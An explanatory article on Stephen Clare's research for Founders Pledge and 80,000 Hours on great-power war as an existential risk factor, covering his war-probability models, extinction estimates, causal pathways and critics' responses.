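# Stephen Clare's Founders Pledge research on great-power conflict as a catastrophic risk

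## What did Clare's report set out to do?

In 2021 Stephen Clare, then a researcher at the donor adviser Founders Pledge, finished a report on how likely great powers are to go to war with one another, how such a war could affect humanity's long-run future, and what a private donor could usefully fund. A great power is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them against its rivals. Over the past five centuries, great powers have fought a major war with one another about twice a century. They have not fought directly since the Korean War ended in 1953, though they have armed against each other, backed opposite sides in other wars and come close to fighting several times.

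Entrepreneurs who join Founders Pledge promise to give away part of what they make when they sell their companies, and its researchers advise them on where to give. Political scientists had already written a great deal about why states fight, and Clare's job was to turn that work into something these donors could act on. In the executive summary, published online as Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, he promises estimates of cost-effectiveness so that readers can compare work on war with work on other causes.

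Clare came to the study of great-power conflict from outside the field. He has a master's degree in natural resource sciences and a bachelor's in arts and science, according to GovAI, an AI governance institute where he later oversaw research programmes. His author page, *Stephen Clare*, lists his title at Founders Pledge as Applied Researcher and mentions work as an analyst for the United Nations Development Programme. He later worked with the philosopher William MacAskill on the book *What We Owe the Future*, and then on international institutions for AI at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

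### Which document is which

Clare kept revising his views in public for two years after the report, so several documents now have similar titles but different numbers.

Clare finished the report in August 2021. It came out on 29 November, according to the bibliography in *Great power conflict*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. (The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.) By February 2022 Clare was calling the report a bit out of date, and he summarised and corrected it in posts on the forum. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), posted on 3 February, explained how rivalry could end in catastrophe. *How likely is World War III?* (2022) followed twelve days later with the forecasts. He had planned a third post on what anyone could do about the problem, but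 the third to appear, in November, was Clare and Martin's *How bad could a war get?* (2022), on the chance that a war escalates until it kills everyone.

Clare then wrote *Great power conflict*, a long 2023 profile for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He posted a summary on the forum that July under the same title. The profile has changed since. Its current version refers to Joe Biden as a former president, and AI is much more central to its opening summary than it was to the July 2023 post.

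The same figure can refer to different estimates in these publications. In the 2021 summary, "about one in three" is the chance of a war on the scale of World War II or larger within a hundred years, while in the 2023 profile it is the chance of any war between great powers before 2050. Founders Pledge's later report on technology races, *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, is a separate piece of work despite its name.

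### Why a longtermist would study war

Longtermism is the view that effects on future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now. On that view, the difference between a disaster that kills everyone and one that kills most people is greater than the difference in deaths, because extinction also prevents all later generations from existing. Longtermists therefore pay special attention to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Besides extinction, Founders Pledge's summary counts a permanent collapse of civilisation or a complete halt to growth and progress as an existential catastrophe.

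World War II killed roughly 3% of the people then alive, and Clare points out that neither world war is noticeable on a graph of total world population. A war would have to kill about thirty times that share to cause human extinction. A donor who cares mainly about extinction could reasonably ask why they shouldn't just fund work on pandemics or nuclear weapons and leave geopolitics to diplomats.

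Clare argues that great-power conflict is an existential risk factor, meaning that it raises the chance of existential catastrophe by making other dangers worse, whether or not it could cause one directly. He uses "conflict" here to cover hostile rivalry as well as fighting.

Clare's main example of great-power tension as a risk factor is the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, but as 80,000 Hours recounts, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing bioweapons for decades, and accidental releases from its research facilities killed dozens of people. False alarms were regular, and leaders were more inclined to read them as attacks when relations were bad. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis,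 an American reconnaissance pilot on a routine Arctic mission got lost and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect him, but he turned back before they met. The same navigation error would have been much less dangerous in a calmer year.

Clare names three people who made the argument before him. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked readers how much their estimate of existential risk over the next century would fall if they knew the great powers would stay at peace. Ord's own answer was about a tenth. Since he put the total risk at one in six, that comes to roughly 1.7 percentage points, more than all natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes combined, as 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* notes. Tse's 2018 talk, *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*,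 proposed preventing such conflict as a cause for effective altruists, on the grounds that war makes both nuclear use and the development of unsafe technology more likely.

The third is Dani Nedal, who was teaching nuclear politics at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Risks From Great-Power Competition*, he separated direct dangers such as nuclear war from the indirect damage that rivalry does to cooperation. He argued that when states distrust each other, they care more about who gains most from a deal than about whether everyone gains, so deals that would benefit all of them fall through. He concluded that longtermists who urge leaders to think further ahead might make them less cooperative, if those leaders foresee a rival overtaking them.

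Clare described his framework as similar to Tse's and Nedal's but more detailed and quantitative. He split the danger into separate chains of events and put a probability on each step, whereas Ord made one overall guess. Clare also calibrated his result against the few existing estimates, so the similarity between his total and Ord's isn't independent confirmation of either.

### Why these four countries

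There is no agreed list of great powers. Clare picked the United States, China, India and Russia, each for a somewhat different reason.

The United States clearly belonged on the list. By Clare's 2022 figures, it accounted for nearly 39% of the world's military spending and had more than 700 bases in over 80 countries. China came next, with about 13% of spending, a fast-growing economy and a first overseas base, in Djibouti. India was included for its potential. Its economy has usually grown by at least 4% a year since the 1980s, and if that continues it will be the world's second largest by 2100. Clare put the chance that all three economies keep growing at ordinary rates through the century at only about 60%. A technological breakthrough could speed growth up enormously, and a pandemic or a political collapse could stop it.

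Clare thought Russia was the most debatable inclusion among the great powers. It accounted for 3.1% of world military spending, less than a tenth of the American share. He included it because of its nuclear arsenal and its record of using force abroad. He was writing weeks before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Others define the great powers differently. Nedal and Tse both started from the five original nuclear powers, which adds Britain and France and leaves out India. Nedal also thought the list depends on the issue, with Pakistan included for nuclear weapons, the European Union for economic regulation, and Japan and probably South Korea for AI.

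One reader of Clare's first forum post objected that if most of the risk comes from future weapons, today's nuclear arsenals are a weaker guide than they seem to which actors matter. A smaller state such as Britain, France or Israel might build a devastating weapon and could then defeat a country with a far larger economy. On this view, the research should cover conflict between any actors with very powerful weapons. Some of the academics Clare consulted made a related complaint. They said that his model left out rogue states and that a regional quarrel can drag great powers into war, as one in the Balkans did in 1914.

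Clare replied that he had to stop somewhere, and that he thought most of the risk comes from dealings among the great powers themselves. 80,000 Hours gives a fuller argument that the four powers are so large and technologically capable that their foreign policies are much more likely to affect the long-term future. This is a decent reason to put the United States and China at the centre. It is a weaker reason to include Russia, which is on the list mostly because of the weapons it already has. That objection is stronger because Clare himself came to attribute nearly all the risk to future technology.

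### Five levels of causes

Clare looked for places where a donor might intervene by sorting the causes of war according to where they operate. He used a standard scheme from international relations, whose levels are the individual leader, groups within the state, the state as a whole, pairs of states, and the international system. He stresses that any real war has causes at several levels.

At the level of individuals, the concern is how leaders think and where their thinking goes wrong, and Clare suggests giving decision-makers better information or training. The next level up is the cabinets and committees in which leaders make decisions. The finding here is that groups tend not to consider all their options and fall back on rules of thumb when they should do a full analysis, so a funder could try to improve how they deliberate.

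At the state level, the evidence suggests that big, powerful countries are more aggressive than small ones. This finding is hard to act on directly, and Clare uses it mainly as a reason to focus on great powers. The 2023 profile mentions some domestic options, such as strengthening democratic institutions so that leaders answer to the people who would suffer in a war, but he was unsure how feasible they were and directed readers to other approaches.

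The findings about pairs of states are firmer. Countries that share a border or dispute territory are far more likely to fight, and past rivalry makes future escalation more likely. By one count in 80,000 Hours, 88% of the wars between 1816 and 1980 began between neighbours, though most neighbours never fight. China and India, for example, fought a border war in 1962, and their soldiers killed each other again in 2020. Democracies almost never go to war with each other. The War of 1812 and World War I are possible exceptions, depending on whether Britain in 1812 and imperial Germany count as democracies.

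Clare was surprised by how strong the evidence for this democratic peace was. But it gives little reassurance here, because it can't explain why the Cold War didn't become a direct war, and of the six possible pairs among his four powers, only the United States and India are both democracies. Looking at pairs of countries does give donors particular relationships to work on, for example by supporting unofficial dialogue or training people who know both countries well.

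The last level is the international system. Clare's summary singles out power transitions, when one state is growing faster than the current leader, as dangerous periods. The usual explanation is a commitment problem. A rising state and a declining one might find a bargain that suits both today, but the rising state will be able to demand better terms later and cannot credibly promise not to. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it is still ahead. Clare sees this problem at the core of relations between the United States and China.

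The danger of power transitions is much less settled. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 in history and found that 12 ended in war. Most other analyses find a smaller effect, according to 80,000 Hours, and Clare has said he thinks Allison's rate is much too high. Another reader of the first forum post pointed to a note in MacAskill's book about research that attributes the danger to countries being equally strong, regardless of which is rising. The reader observed that, if this is right, helping China grow faster would shorten the dangerous period. Few American donors would want to fund that, and the finding is too uncertain to justify a policy in either direction.

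The levels are useful for sorting causes, but they don't explain why two governments would choose something as ruinous as war when almost any negotiated deal would leave both better off. In the 2023 profile Clare took up that question with a framework from the economist Chris Blattman, who gives five reasons why bargaining fails:

- leaders may gain from a war while others pay for it;
- they may want things a settlement cannot supply, such as glory or revenge;
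- they may be unsure how strong the other side is, and decide to call what looks like a bluff;
- they may face the commitment problem;
- they may simply misjudge their rival.

Clare applied these ideas to particular cases such as Taiwan, where he saw intangible stakes on both sides: American credibility and democratic ideals, and Chinese territorial integrity and a sense of past injustice.

### How Clare worked, and the limits he stated

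Clare did most of his research by reading. He worked through several book-length literature reviews, including Greg Cashman's textbook *What Causes War?*, and spoke to about 20 experts. He acknowledged that he had no academic background in international relations or conflict studies and was "by no means an expert". Relying on reviews was sensible for someone in that position, but it can't resolve questions that remain open in the field. In 2023 he noted that researchers still disagree about basic questions such as when deterrence works.

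To estimate the chance of war, Clare averaged the results of three models of how often wars happen, weighting each by how much he believed it. For the chance of catastrophe, he estimated the likelihood of each step in a chain of events. For funding options, he listed possible good and bad outcomes and weighted them by how probable he thought they were. As Clare acknowledged, all three methods rely on personal judgement at the points that matter most, and in 2022 he expected some of his catastrophe estimates to change by a factor of ten as others did more research. Because he wrote his numbers down, critics can see which ones to challenge.

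In the summary, Clare calls the report a first step on an extremely complex topic. He did not look closely at futures in which economic growth takes off or collapses, though either would undermine the assumptions behind his list of great powers. He also did not compare funding in this area with funding for other longtermist causes, such as biosecurity, as robustly as he wanted, which leaves a sizeable gap for donors choosing between them.

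## How likely did Clare think a great-power war was, and how deadly?

Clare put the chance of a major war in the next hundred years at about one in three, using a weighted average of three models. The first assumes that major wars will continue at their historical rate of about two a century. The second assumes that a war of some size breaks out about every two years, and draws each war's size from a Pareto distribution, in which most wars are small but a few are thousands of times deadlier than average. The third assumes that the risk has been considerably lower since World War II than before.

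On its own, a rate of two wars a century would imply an 87% chance of at least one in the next hundred years, so the other two models lowered the result substantially.

### The calculation behind 45%

In February 2022, Clare published a simpler calculation that readers can redo by hand. It compares two explanations of the Long Peace, the decades since World War II in which great powers have mostly avoided fighting each other directly.

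Under the constant risk hypothesis, the yearly chance of great-power war hasn't changed since 1945, and the Long Peace is partly luck. At two wars a century, or 2% a year, the chance of no great-power war from 1945 to 2022 is 0.98^77, or about 21%. Under the durable peace hypothesis, lasting changes such as nuclear deterrence and trade have made war less likely. Clare assumed that these changes cut the yearly risk by 80%, to 0.4%, which raises the chance of 77 years without a great-power war to 0.996^77, or about 73%.

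How far this should move someone depends on where they started. Clare tried to imagine what he would make of the arguments if he didn't know about the 77 years. He settled on 65% for constant risk and 35% for durable peace, mainly because states still compete without a world government above them. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these starting credences by the probability of the peace under that hypothesis:

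- constant risk: 0.65 × 0.211 = 0.137
- durable peace: 0.35 × 0.734 = 0.257

Dividing each by their sum gives about 35% for constant risk and 65% for durable peace, reversing the two credences. Over the next 77 years, the chance of at least one war is 79% under constant risk and 27% under durable peace, for a weighted average of 45%.

Clare also tried a more pessimistic and a more optimistic starting point.

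| Starting credence in constant risk | Credence after 77 years of peace | Chance of war by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 53% | 55% |
| 65% | 35% | 45% |
| 40% | 16% | 35% |

Clare thought this range was probably too narrow, and he was right, because the assumed 80% cut affects the forecast more than the starting credences do. With his starting credences, a 50% cut raises the forecast to about 65%, and a 95% cut lowers it to about 29%.

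### Has war become less likely?

Clare thought the best case for constant risk came from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose book *Only the Dead* looks for trends in conflict over the past two centuries. Braumoeller's preferred measure is how often two states used force against each other each year, relative to the number of pairs that could plausibly fight. He used an algorithm to pick out years when this rate changed by more than chance would explain. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any period since 1800 apart from the world wars. The rate fell around the time the Cold War ended, but only to about its level in the late nineteenth century. He found no trend in how deadly wars are, either. Any apparent decline is within the normal range of variation, according to *What's preventing next world war?*, a summary of his work from Ohio State University's Mershon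 Center.

Clare didn't think this settled the matter. Great-power wars are only about 4% of all wars, so they could have become much rarer without visibly changing Braumoeller's totals.

One reader of Clare's post thought Braumoeller's data were misleading. They came from the Correlates of War dataset, which before 1920 counts a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with Britain and France. Only 23 states qualify in 1816, against about 135 in a dataset with looser rules. The reader argued that Braumoeller was in effect comparing Europe, in the unusually quiet decades after the Napoleonic Wars, with the whole world in the late twentieth century, and that fuller data would probably show a long-run decline. Clare and Martin later listed the missing states as a caveat, since estimates of war size could be biased if those states fought unusually large or small wars.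 The objection weakens one reason for initially leaning towards constant risk, but it doesn't affect the 2% rate, which comes from separate counts of great-power wars over five centuries.

The strongest argument for durable peace is nuclear deterrence. Greg Cashman, whose textbook Clare relied on, reports that most researchers agree nuclear weapons vastly reduce the chance of war between two states that have them. They don't reduce it to zero, since India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999. Nuclear states still have crises and skirmishes with each other, though they seem to avoid escalating them.

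Trade probably reduces the risk of war too. Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated in 2003 that moving a pair of countries from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic interdependence cuts their risk of a fatal dispute by 32%. They put the reduction from growing trade between the United States and China at 27%. Clare accepted that trade lowers the risk but suspected that the studies overstate how much. American trade with China was then only 1.2% of American GDP, disputes usually disrupt trade for just a year or two, and global trade was at a historic high shortly before World War I. Shared membership of international organisations has a smaller effect still. The democratic peace can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union wasn't a democracy.

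Even taken at face value, a reduction of about a third is far below 80%, so durable peace in Clare's model depends mostly on deterrence. He also admitted that his starting credences were not fully independent of the evidence, because researchers proposed many of these explanations after the fact to account for the peace he was trying to ignore.

Another reader complained that neither hypothesis accounts for present conditions, in which China is catching up with the United States and Taiwan is a plausible trigger for war. Graham Allison calls the danger of such power transitions the "Thucydides Trap". The reader suggested a "fluctuating risk" hypothesis, in which the risk of war changes with global conditions. Clare agreed that relations between particular countries should affect the forecast. But he distrusted Allison's high estimate of how often power transitions lead to war, and said he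 would be somewhat surprised if his own forecast of a war between the United States and China this century came out above one in three.

### From a war to an enormous war

Most wars are small even after they pass 1,000 battle deaths, the usual threshold for calling a conflict a war. In the 95 wars that 80,000 Hours takes from the Correlates of War data, the median is 8,000 battle deaths and the average is 334,000, because a handful of huge wars dominate the total. World War II alone had almost 17 million. Braumoeller fitted a curve to these data and estimated that any given war has:

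- about a 1 in 100 chance of matching World War I, with roughly 10 million battle deaths;
- about a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 30 million, around twice World War II;
- at least a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching 8 billion, which would be human extinction.

The curve is a power law, so the probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x^−α. The smaller α is, the more slowly the odds fall as wars get larger. Martin found six papers and one book that fit a power law to battle deaths, with estimates of α between 1.35 and 1.74. Most power laws elsewhere have values between 2 and 3. When α is below 2, the distribution has no finite average, and the formula allows for more battle deaths than there are people alive. By Braumoeller's odds, a war with 8 billion battle deaths is only about 17 times less likely than one with 30 million, though it is about 270 times larger.

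Clare combined these odds with the rate at which wars begin. If wars keep breaking out once every two years, there will be about 38 between 2022 and 2100, and the chance that at least one is twice as severe as World War II is about 18%. For extinction, he doubled Braumoeller's odds to 6 in 10,000 because battle deaths leave out civilians. This gives a chance of about 2.3% over the same period.

Under durable peace, Clare assumed 80% fewer wars and halved the chance that a war escalates to extinction, which lowers the extinction risk to about 0.2%. The chance of a war twice as severe as World War II is between 2% and 4%, depending on whether the halving also applies to it. He gave constant risk a 35% weight and durable peace 65%, which produces an overall chance of about 8% for a war twice as severe as World War II by 2100 and just under 1% for an extinction-level war. Constant risk accounts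 for more than four-fifths of the extinction figure despite its lower weight.

Clare found this part of Braumoeller's work less convincing than the rest. In the model, every war has the same chance of escalating, whoever is fighting, but Clare was much more worried about the border dispute between China and India than about the one between Guatemala and Belize.

### Can the curve reach extinction?

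Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once it had killed 90% of the population. Clare and Martin discussed this objection in their November 2022 post and conceded that the statistics were less reliable than Clare had suggested. Only two of the studies Martin found had tested other curves against the data, and in both cases some also fit well. A lognormal distribution, for example, also has a long tail but implies fewer enormous wars. The data contain so few large wars that revising a handful of death counts could change the estimates a lot.

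Clare and Martin then asked whether anything would stop a war from growing. Two political scientists, Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky, had proposed that public pressure for peace rises as a war draws in more people, and that enormous wars become too complex to manage. Clare and Martin weren't fully convinced by either idea. They looked instead at weapons, and concluded that technology probably limited wars in the nineteenth century but no longer does, given nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and autonomous systems. This is a reasonable argument that an extinction-level war is possible, but it gives little basis for judging whether the chance is 1% or a thousandth of that. Koehler later explained that the objection was about the risk left over once AI, biological and nuclear weapons are set aside, so the disagreement was smaller than it had seemed.

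Vasco Grilo, a frequent writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, went much further. He argued that the tails of real distributions usually start to fall faster than a power law at some point, so extrapolating with a power law greatly overstates the most extreme risks. Clare agreed that his own method probably overestimated the chance of an extinction-level war by quite a bit, and asked to see the numbers.

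In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo measured combatant deaths in each year as a share of world population, then fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest 10% of years by that measure. His preferred estimate of the annual extinction risk from war, the median of the 100 best fits, was 6.36 × 10^−14. Clare's figure works out at about 1.2 × 10^−4 a year, some nine orders of magnitude higher.

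In a comment on Grilo's analysis, Clare accepted that his original estimates were too high and that he should have allowed for more uncertainty about the model. But he thought Grilo had overcorrected. Grilo's estimate of the annual risk implied one extinction-level war about every 15 trillion years, which seemed absurd to Clare given more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and ongoing research into bioweapons. Clare also argued that new technology has shifted the whole distribution, so nineteenth-century wars are a poor guide to what is possible now. Grilo replied that his number was only a starting point drawn from history, to be adjusted for things like weapons technology, but that he would need extraordinary evidence to move it very far.

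Grilo's data are compatible with very different risks of extinction. Among the 102 distributions that fit about equally well by his measure, the annual risk ranged from zero to 15.7%. Aaron Clauset, who has published widely on the statistics of war, told him that this measure of fit is unreliable for heavy-tailed data. Clauset said of the exercise that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". That applies to Clare's 1% as much as to Grilo's figure, because we can't work out the odds of a war that kills everyone from two centuries of wars that each killed no more than a few percent of humanity.

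### What Clare changed in 2023

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare put the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, up from the 22% implied by his 2022 model. He also considered forecasts for particular pairs of countries from the prediction platform Metaculus. In June 2023 these gave a 17% chance of war between the United States and China by 2035, 19% for China and India by 2035, and 20% for the United States and Russia by 2050. The chance of at least one of these wars would be about 46% if they were independent, but they aren't, since one crisis could set off several. Clare's estimate of one in three looks moderate beside these forecasts.

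Clare lowered his estimate for an extinction-level war this century to between 0.025% and 1%. For the low end, he assumed that nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war each contribute about 0.005%. The high end is below the 1.5% that Braumoeller's odds imply over a hundred years, a figure Clare now thought too high. He also became more confident that a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people without killing everyone. He guessed that a war with 80 million to 800 million deaths is two to ten times as likely as one with 800 million to 8 billion.

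Each of Clare's estimates covers a particular event and period.

| Published | Event | Period | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 summary | War on the scale of World War II or larger | Next 100 years | About 1 in 3 |
| 3 February 2022 | Serious, direct conflict between great powers | By 2100 | About 35% |
| 15 February 2022 | Direct great-power war | By 2100 | About 45% |
| 15 February 2022 | War as bad as World War II or worse | By 2100 | About 10% |
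| 15 February 2022 | Extinction-level war | By 2100 | About 1% |
| 2023 | Great-power war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year | Before 2050 | About 30% |
| 2023 | "World War III" | Before 2050 | 10% |
| 2023 | Extinction-level war | This century | 0.025% to 1% |

The entry from Founders Pledge's 2021 summary is the oddest, since six months later Clare gave a war of that size only about a 10% chance. His later estimate covers a slightly shorter period, but that can't explain the gap. The summary probably applied its number to too large a war, since Clare's first 2022 post gives almost the same probability for any serious, direct conflict.

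The 45% figure has a similar problem. The rate of two wars a century is based on what the political scientist Jack Levy called general wars, which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and more than 1,000 battle deaths per million people. The years from 1945 to 2022 were free of major war only under a strict definition like this, because Clare counts the Korean War as direct fighting between great powers. Smaller great-power wars, with a few thousand deaths, should be more likely than the calculation implies.

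### Other forecasters

Five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, reviewed Clare's 2022 estimates. They put the chance of direct great-power war this century at 23.5%, about half his 45%, citing the changed incentives of the nuclear era. They put extinction at 0.1%, compared with his 1%, because they expected Braumoeller's model to break down at the extreme and thought killing everyone through war would be very hard. Clare's later range for extinction includes their figure.

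But the forecasters put the chance of a war as bad as World War II at 25%, compared with Clare's 10%. That is higher than their estimate for a great-power war of any size, which makes sense only if some wars as bad as World War II don't involve great powers on both sides. The forecasters said they were unsure whether the question was meant to include such wars, so their 25% is weak evidence that Clare was too optimistic about how deadly a war would be.

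The Metaculus question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* stood at 22% in September 2026, with about 3,300 forecasters, up from 20% in March 2023. It counts only wars that kill more than 10 million people and involve countries with over 30% of world output or half the world's population. Clare said in 2023 that his model's 22% chance of war by 2050 was in line with this forecast, but his model also includes much smaller wars. His 10% estimate for World War III is more comparable, and it is about half the Metaculus figure.

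Surveys of experts are harder to use. In an older survey of 50 experts by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century, the median forecast was a 20% chance of a war between NATO and Russia within 20 years, and a 10% chance of one between the United States and China. Clare gave the survey little weight because the organisers didn't say who the experts were, how they had collected the forecasts or what exactly would count as a war.

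Respondents to more recent surveys have been more pessimistic. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2025) surveyed 357 strategists and foresight practitioners for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. *Welcome to 2035* reports that 40% expected another world war within ten years, meaning a multifront conflict among great powers. It also reports that 45% expected Russia and NATO to fight each other directly, up from 29% a year earlier. In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 people and again found that more than 40% expected a world war. Of those, 43% thought it would most likely start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. The share of all respondents who expected China to try to take Taiwan by force had risen from 50% to 70% in two years.

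These percentages are shares of respondents and can't be read as probabilities of war. If every respondent had put the chance of a world war at 35%, close to Clare's figure for a much smaller war, they could all have answered no. In their 2025 survey, Aylward and colleagues quote a probability from the historian Philip Zelikow. In the summer of 2024, he put the chance of "worldwide warfare" at 20% to 30% and warned that the period of greatest danger would come within one to three years.

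## How could rivalry lead to existential catastrophe, and how much of the risk is AI?

Clare's 2021 report traced five pathways from great-power tension to existential catastrophe:

- states fail to cooperate against some other danger, such as a pandemic;
- they develop a dangerous technology that causes a disaster;
- they fight a nuclear war;
- the winner of a war makes its own regime permanent worldwide;
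- a war leaves humanity too weak to survive a second disaster.

The Founders Pledge summary notes that the first two pathways don't require anyone to fire a missile. In his first 2022 forum post, Clare quantified the four pathways other than failed cooperation using Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet for calculating with uncertain quantities. He estimated that technological disaster made up more than 99% of the total.

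### Failed cooperation

Governments that expect to fight each other find it harder to agree on other issues. In 2022, Clare gave the example of a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which the United States and Russia had reportedly stymied. 80,000 Hours gives two more examples from later that year. China pulled out of climate talks with the United States to protest American actions over Taiwan, and Russian delegates reportedly held up efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

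Clare was very unsure how much failed cooperation adds to existential risk. A divided world might be safer in some ways, because countries are less likely to all make the same mistake. He thought Covid-19 could have been worse if every country had adopted policies like America's. He left this pathway out of the model because he was too uncertain to put useful numbers on it, although the 2021 summary had ranked it with technology as a source of most of the risk. Technology's 99% is therefore its share of the risk from the four pathways he modelled. If failed cooperation were as dangerous as technology, that share would fall to about half.

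### Technological disaster

The more likely leaders think a war is, the more they will spend on new weapons and the more risks they will take to get them first. Once the weapons exist, someone may use them deliberately or by accident.

To show how much more destructive weapons can become, Clare cited the historian Ian Morris, who estimated that Western nations' capacity to make war grew fiftyfold between 1900 and 2000. Morris called this a guesstimate, but even if it is five times too high, the growth was still tenfold. Another jump of that kind would require weapons at least ten times as destructive as thermonuclear warheads. Clare found it hard to imagine what such weapons would be, and compared himself to a researcher in the 1930s who knew about mustard gas and machine guns but couldn't foresee the atomic bomb.

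Clare worried mainly about accidents and gambles, because a weapon that endangers everyone seems useless to the state that owns it. A weapon might behave differently in battle than in tests, or a losing military might try something untested. One reader of the post thought this overlooked deterrence. A state might want a weapon that could destroy the world because no one would dare attack that state, and the easiest way to make the threat believable is to build a system that would carry it out. This objection is serious because deterrence gives states a reason to build the weapons that Clare expected them to avoid using.

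Tension could also speed up the development of defences, and Clare accepted that a tense world might be safer if those defences prevented enough harm. Much may depend on how hostile the rivals are. In the formal model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that lags in a risky technology waits to use it until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the lagging state isn't very capable.

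### Nuclear war

For a nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, great powers at war would first have to use their nuclear weapons, which they have avoided doing since 1945. The explosions would then have to put enough smoke into the atmosphere to cause a severe nuclear winter, in which cold and darkness ruin harvests. Finally, that winter would have to kill everyone or permanently end civilisation.

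The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated an 11% chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would trigger a severe nuclear winter. She took the underlying climate research at face value, but that research is controversial, so Clare lowered the figure to perhaps 5%. In the later profile, he used an 80,000 Hours estimate of about 0.01% for the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons over a century, and guessed that half of that risk comes from escalation in a major conflict.

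### Totalitarian lock-in

Victors often shape the world after a war. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, were all on the winning side in World War II. Clare worried that new technology could make a victor's control permanent. Better surveillance would help a regime find and crush dissent, and longer lifespans or AI rulers would remove the problem of succession.

Clare put a 1% chance on a global totalitarian takeover after a great-power war, and a 1% chance on such a takeover being so complete that values could never change again anywhere. Together, these imply a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanent lock-in if there is a war. One reader doubted that any system could permanently stop its elites' values from drifting, and thought that locking in China's current system everywhere wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe. The second objection is a disagreement about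 values, so forecasting can't settle it.

Even at these odds, the possibility of lock-in complicates the case for disarmament. Higher British and American military spending before World War II would have looked good for the long-run future if it made Hitler's defeat more likely, even at some added risk of war. Similarly, a government that cuts its forces to calm a rival, out of concern for future generations, might make the rival more likely to win if war comes anyway. Clare thought the danger of a technological disaster far outweighed this concern, but that the concern would matter much more if lock-in were more likely than he assumed.

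Clare gave lasting political change more weight in his later 80,000 Hours profile. He guessed that the risk from a war altering humanity's long-term course is roughly equal to the risk of an extinction-level war, or between 0.025% and 1% this century. His 2022 figure for lock-in comes to only 0.0035%, assuming a 35% chance of war, but the newer category is broader, since a war could do lasting damage to values and institutions without producing a permanent dictatorship. Clare added that AI might make it possible to lock in values this century, so it could matter more than usual which countries come out of a war strongest. He didn't assume that such changes are always bad, since World War II left the world more democratic.

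### A second disaster after a war

Clare also put the risk from a follow-up disaster at around 1 in 10,000 if there is a war. He relied on another analysis by Rodriguez, in which a catastrophe leaves 800,000 people alive. If they live in 80 separate groups, and each group independently has a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all 80 do, and humanity goes extinct, is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600.

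A reader pointed out that Clare had misused this result. Rodriguez examined fairly direct routes from collapse to extinction, and explicitly set aside the possibilities of a second catastrophe and of centuries of stagnation. Her numbers also don't cover futures in which people survive under a permanently terrible regime. Clare agreed to edit the post.

Clare still thought recovery would be quick. Europe rebuilt within years of World War II, and one study found no lasting difference in poverty or population density between the parts of Vietnam that the United States bombed heavily and the rest. Even after a much larger war, he expected the vulnerable period to last about 100 years. The reader replied that 100 years is a long time if humanity is about to make unusually important decisions, such as those about new technology, and that a damaged society might make them badly. Clare conceded that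 he had been assuming those decisions would wait until civilisation recovered, and that this was "pretty questionable".

### Putting numbers on technological disaster

Clare estimated the risk of technological disaster separately for a century with a great-power war and one without. In each case, the risk is the chance that someone invents a transformative weapon, multiplied by the chance that someone then deploys it, multiplied by the chance that this causes an existential catastrophe. The table gives his ranges and, within each, an illustrative value that is not his.

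| Step | Clare's range, with war | Illustrative value | Clare's range, without war | Illustrative value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Above 50% | 60% | Above 50% | 60% |
| Deployment, if invented | 30% to 70% | 50% | 5% to 30% | 15% |
| Catastrophe, if deployed | 0.5% to 25% | 8% | 0.1% to 15% | 5% |
| All three steps | | 2.4% | | 0.45% |

Clare estimates a 35% chance of a serious great-power war by 2100, so the total risk is 0.35 × 2.4% + 0.65 × 0.45%, or about 1.13%.

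If donors could somehow guarantee peace until 2100, the total risk would fall by about 0.68 percentage points, or 60%. The remaining 0.45% exists because states could still invent and misuse a terrible weapon in peacetime.

The total varies widely within Clare's ranges, from about 0.03% with a 50% chance of invention and the lowest values for everything else, to about 9% if invention is certain and the other values are at their highest. Technology would dominate the four modelled pathways across most of this range, but lock-in and a second disaster would account for a noticeable share at the very bottom.

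Several of the academics Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model. They complained that it leaves out rogue states and feedback loops. Clare's calculation takes the chance of war as given, but a new weapon could make war more likely. If an arms build-up raised that chance from 35% to 45% in the example above, the total would rise from 1.13% to 1.33%.

### What the totals measure

Clare estimated that the pathways he modelled carry a total risk of between 1% and 2% by 2100. He described this as the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war, but it also includes technological disasters in a century without such a war.

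He noted that this was close to Toby Ord's estimate of 1.7 percentage points. But the two estimates are less alike than they look, because Ord was estimating how much risk a guaranteed peace would remove. The comparable figure in the example above is 0.68 percentage points, not 1.13%.

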